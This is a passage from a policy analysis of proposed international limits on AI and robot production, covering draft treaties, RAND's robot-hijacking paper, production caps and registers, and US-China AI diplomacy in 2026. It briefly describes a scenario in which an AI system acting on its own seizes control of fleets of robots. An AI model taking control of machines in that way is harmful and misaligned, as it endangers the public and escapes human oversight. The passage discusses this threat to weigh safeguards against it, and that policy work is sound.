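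These limits would not restrict robot factories, and the draft explicitly permits research on "robotics for specific tasks". The coalition would have to decide whether that includes a program that lets one robot do many jobs. The limits might not slow robot software much either. Training OpenVLA, a robot-control model released in 2024, took two weeks on 64 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or roughly 10²² operations, a tenth of what the draft allows for retraining an existing model. Miotti's definition of AI mentions an "embodied robot", but his limits also apply to computing.

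The coalition would first respond to violators with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. If a government or company still worked towards superintelligence, members could use other means to disrupt that work, which would be easier if the chips were in a few known places. But the council could hardly act against China or the United States, because each can veto its decisions. Under the draft, the two governments would therefore verify and enforce compliance in parallel, so each would still have to deter the other by itself.

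### Objections to the draft, and the replies

Critics of global AI controls doubt that governments would ever sign up to them. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) calls pauses largely futile because many countries won't give up AI while their adversaries advance. His evidence includes rising public spending. In March 2023, the British government announced a plan to "turbocharge growth" with AI on the same day that an open letter asked laboratories to pause large training runs for six months.

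Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expect that to change if leaders come to believe there is even a 10% chance of extinction, and they suggest starting with less demanding steps. Thierer's examples show what governments wanted in 2023, when few of them feared losing control of AI. But Scher and colleagues offer no good precedent for leaders giving up such a profitable technology before it has done great harm. Their closest example is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which had little commercial value.

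Thierer also contrasts drones and armed robots, which he calls "tangible and trackable", with computer code, which is neither. He warns that people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. The MIRI team answers that advanced training still takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. That was true in 2025, but by the team's own figures it won't remain true unless the research ban works. Thierer's comparison also makes robots sound easier to control than they are, since a tangible object can still sit unseen in a warehouse.

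A government that tracked researchers and decided who could use large computers might well abuse those powers. Thierer opposes mass surveillance and argues that blocking innovation would deprive people of technologies that reduce other risks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger of abuse but expect worse without an agreement, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They assume that somebody can build a superintelligence soon and keep control of it. If that is wrong, the surveillance would remain but the benefit would be much smaller.

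The draft may also be too lenient. Chips would keep running in declared data centres, so a country that expelled the inspectors could start a banned training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues say that if states dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They think good monitoring makes dismantling unnecessary. For now, stopping robot production would cost much less than stopping chip production.

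### RAND's narrower limits on robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry that a single software update could put millions of robots under hostile control. An enemy state, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own might take over machines that people had bought for ordinary work. In one scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the emergency services' routes. The millions include self-driving cars and drones, and only a tiny share are humanoids.

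Vermeer and colleagues conclude that broad bans on robots "are not likely to be desirable or feasible", except for the most sensitive combinations of capabilities and settings. They doubt that the interested parties would agree on a ban, because robots are so valuable to the economy. They also expect some manufacturers to follow the wording of a ban while evading its purpose, and inspectors to struggle with the number of machines. The wheeled humanoids that fall outside the GUARD Act show that the concern about wording is justified. The paper is only indirect evidence about a production halt, because it considers bans on using or selling robots with certain capabilities, mostly within the United States, and doesn't examine robot factories or their suppliers.

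The paper gives several examples of narrower rules. Governments could forbid the use of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in robot control software, where AGI is described as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Each robot would instead use software specialised for its job. Governments could allow software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. They could limit gardening robots to a low top speed and robots that care for the elderly to a weak grip. The paper also proposes banning civilian sales of armed robots that combine general abilities with AGI. Governments might ban robots from some sensitive places if they combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing for an AGI model.

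Requiring robots to receive software updates only by cable would stop a hacker from reprogramming them by radio while they work. Anyone could test compliance by buying a robot and trying to update it without a cable. The rule would not stop a harmful update from the maker, or from a government that controlled the maker, because the charging station would deliver it like any other update.

Limits on speed and strength are harder to remove when they are built into the hardware, because an update can remove a software limit but someone has to replace a weak motor by hand. A rule against onboard AGI is harder to check, since an inspector can't easily tell a specialised control program from a general one. A limit on onboard computing power would miss robots controlled from a data centre. Another rule in the RAND paper might address this by blocking wireless signals from all but authorised controllers.

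These rules are mainly meant to prevent hijacking. A country that wanted robots to build more robots could obey most of them, because its machines would be doing what their owner intended.

### Caps, licences and registers

A yearly production cap would slow the growth of the fleet directly. If a treaty allowed the world to build 60,000 robots in its first year, which is Smart Analytics Global's forecast for 2026, and 20% more each year after that, makers would take about eight years to build a million robots in total. If output doubled every year, they would take just over four. A cap would also meet less resistance than a halt because makers' businesses could keep growing.

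Inspectors could check compliance with a cap by using serial numbers and records of parts, though cheating would be harder to spot than under a ban. States would also have to divide the quota, and China would probably ask for a share close to its present one. The MIRI draft would similarly let its council limit yearly chip production to replacements and a modest expansion, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

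Licensing large plants would let regulators decide how much to slow the growth of manufacturing capacity. For example, a company that planned to make more than 1,000 robots a year would need a permit before it started building the plant. The permit could set conditions on output, staffing and security. If governments published the permits, outsiders would know about new capacity in advance and could tell that any large plant missing from the list was illegal.

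A company could avoid the threshold by opening ten plants that each made 990 robots. The MIRI draft forbids states to split up chip clusters to get under a threshold. A robot licence would need a similar rule, based on each company's total output. Governments that license their own favoured companies would be harder to deal with. Beijing wants its robot industry to grow, so it might approve every application unless the treaty also had a cap.

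A third option is to ban factories where robots build robots without human workers. It would target the fastest kind of growth, in which the number of workers no longer limits production. Some factories already make simpler robots this way. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial arms, has run robot-building lines for weeks at a time without supervision. A ban that covered only general-purpose robots would disrupt little production now, because people still do most of the assembly of these robots.

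The rule would need to set a minimum, such as 20 hours of human work for each robot. At first this would hardly limit output, because 10,000 full-time workers could build a million robots a year. A hundred million a year would take a million workers. The rule would mainly serve to keep people in the factories who could report a violation or refuse to continue. A plant that made 100,000 robots a year would need about 1,000 workers. To check that they are there, satellites can photograph staff car parks, and inspectors can compare payrolls with output. A company might meet the rule by paying people to sit beside the machines, but those people could still report what they saw.

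Registering each machine would tell governments how many robots there are, who owns them and where to find them if a fleet has to be shut down, but it would not slow production. The United States already requires owners to register most drones, which must also broadcast their identity in flight. Vermeer and colleagues suggest a similar beacon for robots. An inspector who saw thirty robots in a warehouse but received only twenty signals would know that something was wrong. Like activation records, beacons would mostly catch companies and private owners rather than governments.

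Only the cap would directly delay the arrival of millions of robots. But the register and the ban on unstaffed factories are cheap enough to start before governments agree on a cap, and the register would supply the count that a cap needs.

### Joint restraint on AI in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Admitting evaluators doesn't by itself slow AI development, and none of the three steps concerns robots.

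On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures concern how AI companies supervise themselves. Neither Tesla nor any of the large Chinese humanoid makers signed.

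Early that month, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much more far-reaching bill that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. It would also direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. He had not yet released the full text, and the measures he described apply to AI systems rather than robots.

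The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they would meet by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also announce a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The statements differ mainly in that the US one calls the technology "super intelligence". On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

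Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that they agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is the closest the two governments have come to a joint rule that could affect robots. It might restrict how armies use armed robots, but it would not limit how many robots factories build.

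Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to China's account of their meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI. But neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*), and Beijing had threatened countermeasures that week over the new American rule on chips in foreign data centres. Trump suggested in an interview that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). So American chip policy is meant to keep a lead over China rather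 than to slow both countries down.

Neither government's statement on the dialogue mentions robots, nor does Bessent's description of its agenda. What the two governments have agreed so far resembles the early parts of the draft treaties. Miotti's text includes a hotline between leaders, and Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. If either government wanted to discuss robots there, a shared register would be an easier first request than a halt, because it would let Chinese factories keep running.
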